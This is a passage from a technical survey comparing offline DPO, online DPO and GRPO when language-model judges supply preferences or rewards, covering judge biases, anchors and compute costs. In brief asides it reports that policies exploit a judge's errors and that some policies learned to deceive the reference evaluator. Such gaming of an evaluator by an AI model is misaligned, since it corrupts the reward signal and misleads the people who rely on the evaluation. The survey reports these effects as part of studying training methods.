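$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the optimal policy is $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen answers, so training can only match those answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the policy can become. But at the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10, and the optimal policy moves much further from the reference policy than $\pi_w$ does. The formula is therefore consistent with Geng's finding that a policy can surpass both answers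 in its training pairs.

The two studies still differ on how much it helps to have chosen answers much better than the policy's own. In Pan's experiments, such answers accounted for most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, since plain fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers reached 35.8%, close to the 36.5% from DPO. In Geng's, however, training on weak pairs scored 36.1 on the same benchmark, while training on the original Tülu pairs, which had much better chosen answers, scored 32.8. A scalar model that defines "best" may favour the same kinds of answers as the AlpacaEval grader, which would exaggerate the importance of quality in Pan's results. Both studies found that widening an already clear gap between chosen and rejected answers adds little.

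The source of the rejected answers may matter more than their quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data whose rejected answers came from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen answers were low-quality, the same change raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

A dataset may also contain far more pairs than the policy needs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a DPO-trained model to calculate the implicit reward of both answers in every pair. They kept the 10% of pairs in which the chosen answer's reward exceeded the rejected answer's by the least, and trained a Tülu policy on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

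| Dataset | Source of labels | All pairs | Smallest-lead 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Humans | 17.84 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | Synthetic | 18.13 | 20.56 | 19.60 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 18.44 | 18.41 | 17.53 |
| RLHFlow | Synthetic | 18.74 | 19.85 | 18.57 |

Models trained on a random tenth of the pairs scored within 1.3 points of those trained on the full dataset, and beat them once. Choosing the hard pairs instead added 0.9 to 1.3 points. Training on fewer pairs saves training time but not judging, because the pairs had already been labelled. The absolute scores can't be compared with Pan's, because the same starting model scored 2.57% here and 12.7% in Pan's evaluation.

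Geng advises making gaps wide and Qi prefers small ones, but their gaps measure different things. Geng's is the difference in quality between two answers, while Qi's is how well a trained model already separates them. Two answers can differ clearly in quality in a way the model hasn't learned to reward. Qi and colleagues also keep pairs with negative gaps, where the model ranks the answers against the label. Some of these labels will be wrong, so the method could concentrate a weak judge's mistakes in the tenth of pairs it keeps.

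### Models that judge their own answers

A policy that can judge responses can also label its own preference pairs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B for both roles. In each round, the model wrote several candidates per prompt, scored them using a judging prompt, and was trained by DPO on the resulting pairs. The updated model then wrote and judged the next set. After three rounds, it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, though here too, some of the gain may reflect preferences that the model shared with AlpacaEval's grader. Yuan and colleagues report that the model's judging also improved.

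*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version in which the model writes no verdict. An answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy, $\pi_t$. With $\pi_t$ also serving as the reference, the formula for the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

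At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If one answer starts at 60% and the only other answer at 40%, the first reaches 69% after one round and 96% after three. This helps when the model's most probable answer is usually right but the model rarely produces it. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes more confident in it. A written verdict can add information that the probabilities lack, such as a check of the reasoning, but the judge still misses the same errors as the policy.

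The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another limit, which is that if the judging doesn't improve along with the answers, the feedback stops improving and the policy begins to exploit the judge's errors. A later method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third task in which the model rates its own verdicts. DPO then trains the model's judging as well as its answers, and the method includes a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution, so a late error doesn't have to mean rejecting the whole answer.

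*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds preference pairs without a judge. A proposer model writes a question and a hint, the policy answers with and without the hint, and the hinted answer becomes the chosen one. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The Llama model's AlpacaEval score rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while the Qwen model's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. These are modest gains from little data, with only 730 pairs in the Qwen experiments. Huang and colleagues didn't train a self-judging version on the same questions, so it's unclear whether removing the judge helped.

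### How a taste for length enters the dataset

A mild bias in the judge can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a policy writes long and short answers equally often, and the judge's preference for length makes 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones long. Pan's formula then multiplies the odds of a long answer by $(1.5/0.667)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 3,300 at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training moves the policy in this direction but stops far short of the optimum.

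Geng and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case with a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When they reversed the preference, it wrote 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the number hardly changed. The model had learned whether more or fewer headings were preferred and went far beyond the numbers in the examples. It could do the same with length.

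Judges can mistake length for quality. In an example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a judge compared two answers to a chemistry question. Despite instructions to ignore length, it preferred a longer answer that discussed more options but reached the wrong one. A version that checked many principles made the same mistake. The version that solved the problem before judging chose the shorter, correct answer, so this approach may correct the bias when a question has a definite solution.

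Response length can also distort the measured benefit of a filter. On UltraFeedback, training on the pairs selected by Qi and colleagues gave a raw win rate of 19.52%, compared with 16.82% for the full dataset, but controlling for length removed this advantage and left both at about 18.4%. Qi and colleagues report further tests that rule out length as the sole explanation for their results.

The Olmo team capped the length difference between paired answers. G-Zero discards pairs whose chosen answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one, and it changes the loss. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so a long answer can contribute more than a short one. G-Zero divides each sum by the number of tokens:

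$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This removes the advantage that length has in the loss, but not a preference for length in the labels.

### Judges that favour their own kind

Judges also favour writing that resembles their own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings in AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 model as judge, with those from human votes on LMArena. AlpacaEval 2 ranked the judge model one place higher than the voters did, and ranked three Vicuna models, which were trained on the outputs of OpenAI models, an average of 1.33 places higher. Four models are too few for a firm estimate, but the Vicuna result suggests that the bias extends to models trained on a judge's outputs.

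Li and colleagues call this preference leakage and measure it in a controlled experiment. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. Both teachers then compared the two students' outputs. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its score is 20%. The table gives average scores for different links between the judge and the student.

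| Link between judge and student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The setup in the last row is the closest to filtering. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the students on human-written data, then had each judge label two answers to every instruction. When the judge only chose between answers, the bias was less than a quarter of what it was when the judge wrote them. If a student's win rate averages 50%, a score of 5.2% means it wins about 52.6% of comparisons under its own judge and 47.4% under the other. This effect is small, but larger than many of the differences between judges in the Mix-GRM experiment.

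The effect also depends on the models and the type of question. Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when those two models judged them. Bias was smallest on mathematics questions and larger on questions with several acceptable answers.

The judges favoured their students' answers without reliably recognising them. They identified those answers with at most about 53% accuracy, close to chance. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to pick a student's teacher from three candidates was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting had a similar effect, while changing individual words reduced the score less.

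Li and colleagues tested ways to reduce a judge's bias towards its own students, using human-labelled comparisons in which GPT-4 judged its students against other models. They measured error bias, the rate at which the judge wrongly prefers its student minus the rate at which it wrongly prefers the other model. Step-by-step reasoning reduced error bias from 17.8 points to 15.6, but it rose slightly with a warning in the prompt (18.3) and with paraphrased answers (18.7). Contextual calibration worked best, reducing it to 7.3 by estimating the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjusting its scores.

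These tests measured the judges' verdicts and did not evaluate policies trained on the corrected labels. In the Mix-GRM experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote every training answer, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard commonly use GPT-4 models as graders. Some of the policies' gain over the starting model may therefore be leakage, meaning that graders favour policies trained on a related model's answers. Leakage is less of a concern when comparing the five judges, because all five policies learned from GPT-4o mini's answers.

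## How does online RL use the same judge?

Online reinforcement learning can use the same judge model, with the same instructions, as the one that labels a fixed dataset. The judge evaluates new answers as the policy changes, whereas labelling a fixed dataset doesn't cover the answers that the trained policy later writes. Online training also requires a number for every answer, and how developers turn verdicts into numbers affects what the policy learns and how much compute the judging takes.

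### One step of GRPO

PPO, the older online method, trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers instead. One step has five parts:

1. Sample. The current policy writes a group of answers, often eight, to each prompt in a batch.
2. Judge. The judge evaluates the answers, and a program converts its verdicts into rewards.
3. Normalise. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
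4. Update. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Repeat. The updated policy writes new answers, and the judge starts again.

Normalising gives each answer an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In the running example, the judge scores A, B, C and D at 8, 8, 7 and 4. The mean is 6.75 and the standard deviation 1.64, so the advantages are 0.76, 0.76, 0.15 and −1.68. All four answers contribute to the update, whereas a best-against-worst pair would use only B and D.

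Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. For one token, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. When Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GRPO to train judges, they set the two limits to 0.2 and 0.3. With these values, a token in B gains nothing more once it is 1.3 times as likely as before, and the pressure on a token in D stops at 0.8 times. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty like the one in DPO's objective. Liu and colleagues left it out because it brought no improvement.

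Repetition is the main difference from training on a filtered dataset. When the judge rewards a trait, more of the next answers have it, and the judge rewards it again. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, gives an approximate equation for this process. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers has some trait, and their rewards are $g$ within-group standard deviations above those of the other answers. The log-odds of the trait, $L$, then change at the rate

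$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $k$ is a constant of the training set-up. For the same $g$, the log-odds rise 2.8 times as fast when half the answers have the trait as when a tenth do. A trait that never appears can't spread, because the judge has nothing to reward. In a companion equation, the average reward rises in proportion to its spread within groups. After fitting $k$ on a single run, Reflection used this equation to predict reward gains across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

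### Online DPO

Online DPO is a compromise between DPO on a frozen dataset and GRPO. The policy generates two answers to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a training step on that pair using the ordinary DPO loss. The updated policy then generates the next pair. The self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues were only partly online, because they generated and judged new pairs only at the start of each round.

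If the policy samples A and D, the judge needs one call to choose A. As in offline DPO, the judge only has to rank the answers, not measure how much better A is. But the pairs go out of date as the policy changes, so the developer has to collect new verdicts throughout training.

### Why GRPO needs more than an order

Best-of-N only needs the judge to identify the best answer, and DPO only needs it to identify the better of two. GRPO multiplies each answer's update by its advantage, so the size of the differences between rewards also matters.

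In one of Beam's training tasks, the policy answers factual questions, and a judge gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If the policy has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ on average, so it should answer when $p$ is above 0.5. If declining earned 0.9, the three outcomes would keep the same order, but the policy should answer only when $p$ is above 0.9.

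In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues work out which changes to the rewards are harmless. Let $q_i$ be an answer's true quality, and let its reward be $bq_i + d$, with $b$ positive. The advantage is then

$$\frac{(bq_i+d)-(b\mu_q+d)}{b\,\sigma_q} = \frac{q_i-\mu_q}{\sigma_q},$$

the same as if the true quality had been the reward. Doubling every score or adding ten to it therefore has no effect. A change in the relative gaps does have an effect, even if the order stays the same.

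The table shows the advantages in the running example under four ways of constructing the reward. The expected scores for A and B are 8.0 and 8.3, as before. An answer's win rate is the share of the other three answers that it beats. In the knockout, A meets D and B meets C, and each answer gets one point per win.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.15 | −1.68 |
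| Expected scores | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.10 | −1.66 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Points from one knockout | 0.30 | 1.51 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The choice of format reverses the sign of C's update. With scores, D's low score pulls the mean below 7, so C is above average and training makes it more likely. Win rates don't show how bad D is. C loses to two answers and beats one, so it is below average and training makes it less likely. If the scores are accurate, the policy should learn to write more answers like C. If the judge compares answers well but scores them badly, the win rates are the better guide, and they also separate A from B.

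Ties are more harmful in online RL than in selection. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Judges' written scores often tie, so Liu and colleagues used expected scores on a 0–9 scale as rewards.

Rewards that differ by a tiny amount cause the opposite problem. Suppose a judge gives four answers probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 of being better than a reference answer. The differences are probably noise, but dividing them by the rewards' standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as if the judge had confidently ranked the four answers.

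### Rewards from rankings

This problem affects the most obvious way to get a reward from a pairwise judge. The judge compares each new answer with a reference answer, and the probability of the winning token becomes the reward. Wang and colleagues point out that when the judge reasons first, this probability often collapses towards certainty. It also measures the judge's confidence, which may not match the difference in quality between the two answers.

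Their experiments suggest that this wastes much of a judge's ability. Their small Llama judge clearly beat the scalar model at choosing between two answers, perhaps partly because only the judge learned from the annotators' written reasons. But when its token probabilities served as the reward in GRPO, the policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5% for the policy trained with the scalar model.

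Wang and colleagues therefore discard the probabilities and count wins. In one version, the judge compares every pair of answers in the group. In the other, it compares each answer with a set of anchor answers from a fixed reference policy. The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a Llama policy that reasons before it answers. The judge receives only the final answers.

| Reward in GRPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
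|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before GRPO) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
| Judge, token probability | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| Judge, wins against eight anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| The same, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

Counting wins against anchors instead of using probabilities raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 39.4%, and voting added the rest of the gain. Language models grade the first two benchmarks, but the score also improved on MATH-500, which has checkable answers, so the gain doesn't come only from matching the preferences of a similar grader.

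The better results required many more judge calls. With eight answers per prompt, the probability method needs eight calls, comparing all pairs needs 28, and comparing each answer with eight anchors needs 64, or 512 with voting. Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to reduce the number of calls, but they do so only when groups are large or anchors are few. For groups of eight, that means three anchors or fewer.

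Voting also helps resolve preference cycles. Suppose B beats A by seven votes to one, A beats C by six to two, and C beats B by five to three. The program accepts the clearest results first, so it places B above A and A above C. This puts B above C, overriding the closest vote. Without this correction, AlpacaEval 2 scores were 0.6 points lower with the smaller reward models and 1.9 points lower with the larger ones.

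Wang and colleagues argue that win counts reflect differences in quality, because a much better answer beats more rivals. This holds when answers are compared with anchors that cover a range of quality. But when the answers in a group are compared with each other, a judge with no ties or cycles always produces evenly spaced win counts. Four answers get three, two, one and no wins, whether the worst answer is terrible or only slightly worse than the third. Since these rewards still work better than token probabilities, distinct and correctly ordered rewards may matter more in practice than accurate distances.

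### Anchors and how they wear out

Beam's developers wanted graded rewards with fewer comparisons. For open-ended conversation, their judge compares each answer with one fixed anchor for that prompt, using a rubric of nine attributes such as correctness, coverage and tone. It returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which are mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1. Each answer takes one call, as in pointwise scoring. If the anchor were about as good as C, the judge might rate A and B as favoured, C as equal and D as strongly disfavoured. With evenly spaced levels, C's advantage would then be zero.

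Reflection tried the alternatives and found the problems described above. Pointwise scores within each group spanned only about a quarter of the reward range. Token probabilities saturated during training and gave nearly the maximum reward even when the difference in quality was small or non-existent.

The developers also fixed the order of presentation for each prompt, so that the policy's answers came either always first or always second. A judge's bias towards the first position then shifts every score in the group by roughly the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. Best-of-N can do the same if it compares every candidate with a fixed anchor, but not if it compares the candidates with each other. Length bias doesn't cancel, because answers in a group differ in length, and Reflection subtracted a separate penalty for it.

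A fixed anchor becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once the judge strongly favours every answer in a group over the anchor, the rewards are equal and learning stops. Reflection found that weak anchors caused this problem from the start of training, and that answers from mid-sized models caused it by the end. Anchors from the current policy would improve with it, but Wang and colleagues advise against them because the same answer would then receive a lower reward as training went on.

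*RankBuffer* (2026) proposes anchors that the program updates gradually. The anchors for each prompt are earlier answers ranked by quality, initially four of them. The judge reads this list and places each new answer in one of the gaps. If several land in the same gap, the judge ranks them in a further call. Suppose new answers A and B land above the top anchor, C in the middle and D at the bottom. Placing the four answers takes four calls and ranking B ahead of A takes a fifth, whereas comparing all pairs would take six. The program then assigns evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1. It adds an anchor when an answer falls outside the current range or a gap becomes crowded, and drops unused anchors.

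After four passes through the prompts, the average list had grown from 4 anchors to 7.5. Most anchors near the top were answers that had beaten the previous best, which suggests the policy had improved beyond the original list. Updating the list raised the average score on four benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. But in a second version, whose first anchors came from the policy itself, a list frozen after the first pass scored higher than a continually updated one, 56.5 to 55.3. The advantage of continual updating is therefore uncertain.

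### Fewer calls, but not always less time

The *RankBuffer* experiments compared several reward methods using the same Qwen3-8B policy, the same judge and 200 training steps. The table shows the total number of successful judge calls and the average benchmark score. The policy scored 35.0 before training.

| Reward method | Judge calls | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores | 31,374 | 53.1 |
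| RankBuffer | 36,861 | 57.3 |
| Three knockouts per group | 84,000 | 56.8 |
| RRC, all pairs | 104,028 | 57.7 |
| RRC, seven fixed anchors | 218,914 | 51.6 |

RankBuffer came within half a point of the all-pairs method with about a third of the calls. Each call is longer, however, because the judge has to read the whole list of anchors, so RankBuffer used 3.5 times as many judge tokens as pointwise scoring with 17% more calls. It also relies on repeated prompts, since a prompt that appears only once has no earlier answers to reuse.

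The anchor method came last here, although it did best in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Its anchors came from a public dataset instead of a reference policy, and the policy being trained may have learned to beat nearly all of them. The model that supplied the rewards also graded the benchmarks, so some of the differences in the table may reflect how well each method trained the policy to match that model's preferences.

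*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the knockout method. Each answer gets a point for every match it wins, and the program adds up the points over several knockouts with new random draws. Repetition matters more for training than for selection. In the running example, a single knockout always returns B, but it gives C and D the same reward unless A meets B in the first round, in which case A gets no points and C gets one.

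Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write research reports, generating eight reports per prompt. The table shows the judge calls per prompt, the training time, and the score on a research benchmark after the first pass through the data. The pointwise row averages five scoring methods.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 |
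| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 |

The number of calls doesn't reliably predict how long a method takes. One knockout makes fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took five times as long. Each knockout call covers two long reports, and a knockout among eight reports needs three rounds in sequence. Waiting between rounds can't fully explain the difference, though, because comparing all pairs requires no waiting and was the slowest method.

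The scores are just as hard to interpret. A fourth knockout per group initially appears to lower the score by six points, but after the second pass, four knockouts scored 55.0 and three scored 47.8. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this large could be chance. After the second pass, the best pointwise method had also caught up with all-pairs comparison, with 50.7 against 50.6. The best knockout settings stayed ahead, but here too the same model supplied the rewards and graded the results.

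### Judging once or judging throughout

Liu and colleagues trained a policy on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each and ran the reasoning judge on another four such machines. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge used about 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as training the policy and generating its answers. Their most thorough judge with 8 billion parameters wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, while a version trained to reason briefly wrote 43. The reference evaluator gave higher scores to policies trained with the longer reasoning, though partly because those policies had learned to deceive the evaluator.

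Training took roughly six times as long with pairwise judging on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take a month, and Liu and colleagues ran no larger experiments of this kind.

The run also needed many more verdicts than a filtered dataset does. Each step used a batch of 1,024, with eight answers per prompt. The run needed about 9.8 million verdicts if the batch size counts prompts, as is usual in the software they used, or 1.2 million if it counts answers. Khaki and colleagues scored about 165,000 answers once to build their DPO dataset.

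The gap widens further over multiple runs because DPO runs with different settings can share the same labels. Changing a setting in GRPO changes the policy's answers, so the judge has to evaluate a new set in every run. Yang and colleagues tested ten knockout settings, and each run took about 1,700 to 3,600 processor-hours, including training.

Online training can also require new human labels. Reflection collected them every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, and used them to recalibrate its judges. Annotators valued coverage most in early versions of the model but cared more about focus in later ones, so a judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage. Recalibration seems to have kept the automatic evaluation accurate, since it predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM 5.2, another open-weight model,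 and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

### One judge in both roles

Developers can use the same judge as both a filter and a reward. In deliberative alignment, a safety training method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, the judge first filtered the examples for supervised fine-tuning, then supplied a reward for new answers during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the filtered examples gives the policy a reasonable starting point, so its samples already include answers the judge should reward.

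In Beam's training on factual questions, the judge that supplied the rewards also filtered prompts instead of answers. Before reinforcement learning, the policy answered each candidate question 16 times, and the judge scored every attempt. Reflection discarded questions on which all 16 attempts earned the same reward, because identical rewards give no advantages to learn from. It then sorted the remaining questions into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. Among the questions with low rewards, it kept only those that the policy had declined to answer at least once, so that training had at least one such response to reinforce.

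## Does online training beat filtering when the judge is the same?

A developer with a working judge can use it once to label a fixed dataset, or keep using it throughout training. Online training has produced the better policy in most direct comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But the best-controlled comparisons used scalar reward models, and the online runs often learned from more verdicts as well as newer ones.

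### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Ideally, the online and offline runs have the same judge, prompts, starting policy, number of sampled answers and number of judge calls. The last two are the hardest to match. Suppose an offline run samples and judges four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, then trains on the resulting pairs five times. An online run that goes through the same prompts five times samples and judges four new answers per prompt on every pass. It uses 200,000 judge calls, compared with 40,000 for the offline run, and if it produces a better policy, the extra calls could be the reason. With the same number of samples and judge calls, the offline run could judge 20 answers per prompt and choose its pairs from a much larger pool.

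Early studies changed too many things at once to settle the question. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), Shangmin Guo and colleagues used a prompted language model to label pairs sampled from the current policy, and human raters preferred the results to those of offline DPO. Two other 2024 papers compared DPO with PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues found that a well-implemented PPO did better on every task they tried. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% on general tasks, while better preference data brought gains of up to 8%.

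Comparing DPO with PPO varies both the loss and the source of the answers, though the two can be chosen separately. Online DPO applies the offline loss to fresh answers. *Humanline* (2025) describes the reverse, a version of GRPO that trains on a fixed preference dataset and treats each stored pair as a group of two. With only two rewards, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of 1 and −1, so the advantages depend only on which answer is labelled as preferred.

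Four studies come closer to a fair test, though each leaves something uncontrolled. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the same loss to stored pairs and to pairs from the current policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the copy of the policy that generates answers gets the latest weights. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran offline and online DPO with the same reward model. *Reward Reasoning Model* used the same judge for best-of-N, DPO and GRPO. The table shows what each study kept the same across its methods.

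| Study | Judge | Prompts | Starting policy | Samples and judge calls | Written verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Different | Same | Same | Different | No |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Unclear | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Different | No |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | Same | Different | Different | Different | Yes |

Only one of the studies uses a generative judge, and that study also changed more between the methods it compared than any of the others. Any claim that online training makes better use of a generative judge than filtering does therefore relies on results from scalar reward models.

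### One reward model, used offline and online

Peng and colleagues built their reward model from the reactions of real users. A language model read follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and sorted the users' satisfaction into levels. After filtering, this produced 186,000 examples with four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The reward is the level that the model expects:

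$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{level} > k \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the conversation together with the answer. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both versions of DPO used the same 20,000 prompts. The offline version sampled four answers per prompt from the original policy, while the online version sampled eight from the current policy. Both paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

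| Benchmark | Before training | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 83.6 | 84.3 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.7 | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 58.6 | 62.6 |

Offline DPO raised the average by 0.5 points, and online DPO raised it by 4.5. Online DPO with a different reward model, ArmoRM, reached 60.4, also better than the offline result. In this experiment, switching from offline to online training made more difference than changing the reward model.

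The unequal number of candidates probably explains a small part of the gap. In the normal model, the best and worst of eight answers differ by 2.85 standard deviations in score, compared with 2.06 for four answers. The online pairs therefore had a clearer contrast and probably fewer wrong labels. But Geng and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both found that increasing an already clear contrast adds little, so a four-point gain from this alone would be surprisingly large.

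Lanchantin and colleagues started from the same Llama model and got a much larger improvement from offline DPO. They used a scalar reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and 1,000 prompts from WildChat. In separate runs, they trained on mathematics problems with an automatic checker instead of a reward model. GPT-4o graded the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard answers in the table. A dash marks a setting with no reported result.

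| Training method | Steps between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 100 | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO | 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO achieved 24% of the online DPO gain on AlpacaEval 2, 46% on Arena-Hard and 56% on MATH-500. So the offline gain can be substantial, even though Peng and colleagues found almost none in their experiment. The two teams used different reward models, prompts and training settings, any of which might explain the difference.

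Online DPO and GRPO finished close together, with each ahead on one of the chat benchmarks. This suggests the freshness of the answers matters more than the choice between these two losses. Still, refreshing the answers every 100 steps was enough for the full gain on mathematics. On chat, that interval made training unstable, but refreshing every five or ten steps worked nearly as well as refreshing every step. The low Arena-Hard score for ten steps may be a quirk of the grader, because GPT-4-1106 scored the three settings almost equally, at 59.4 for ten steps, 60.7 for five and 60.1 for one.

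Two side effects make the chat gains less impressive. Answers grew longer during online training because Athene-RM gives longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues accounted for this when choosing which version of each policy to keep, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but some of the advantage may still come from optimising for Athene-RM's scores. Online DPO on the chat prompts alone also cut the policy's MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this loss, and the resulting policy scored 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

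### With an equal number of verdicts

An experiment outside language modelling did match the number of verdicts. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applies DPO to models that predict protein structures, with a fixed number of calls to an oracle, the external scorer whose ratings guide the training. It measures quality by TM-score, a standard measure of similarity between two structures, where 1 is a perfect match.

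Online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 scorer calls. Online DPO was clearly ahead with 500 calls and averaged 0.708 with 1,000, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many calls it used. The extra calls therefore helped only when the scored structures came from the updated model. These results cover one protein, with five runs per setting, and a structure scorer may have little in common with a language model judging prose. Still, they show that online training can outperform offline training with the same number of scores, though it may need a fairly large number to do so.

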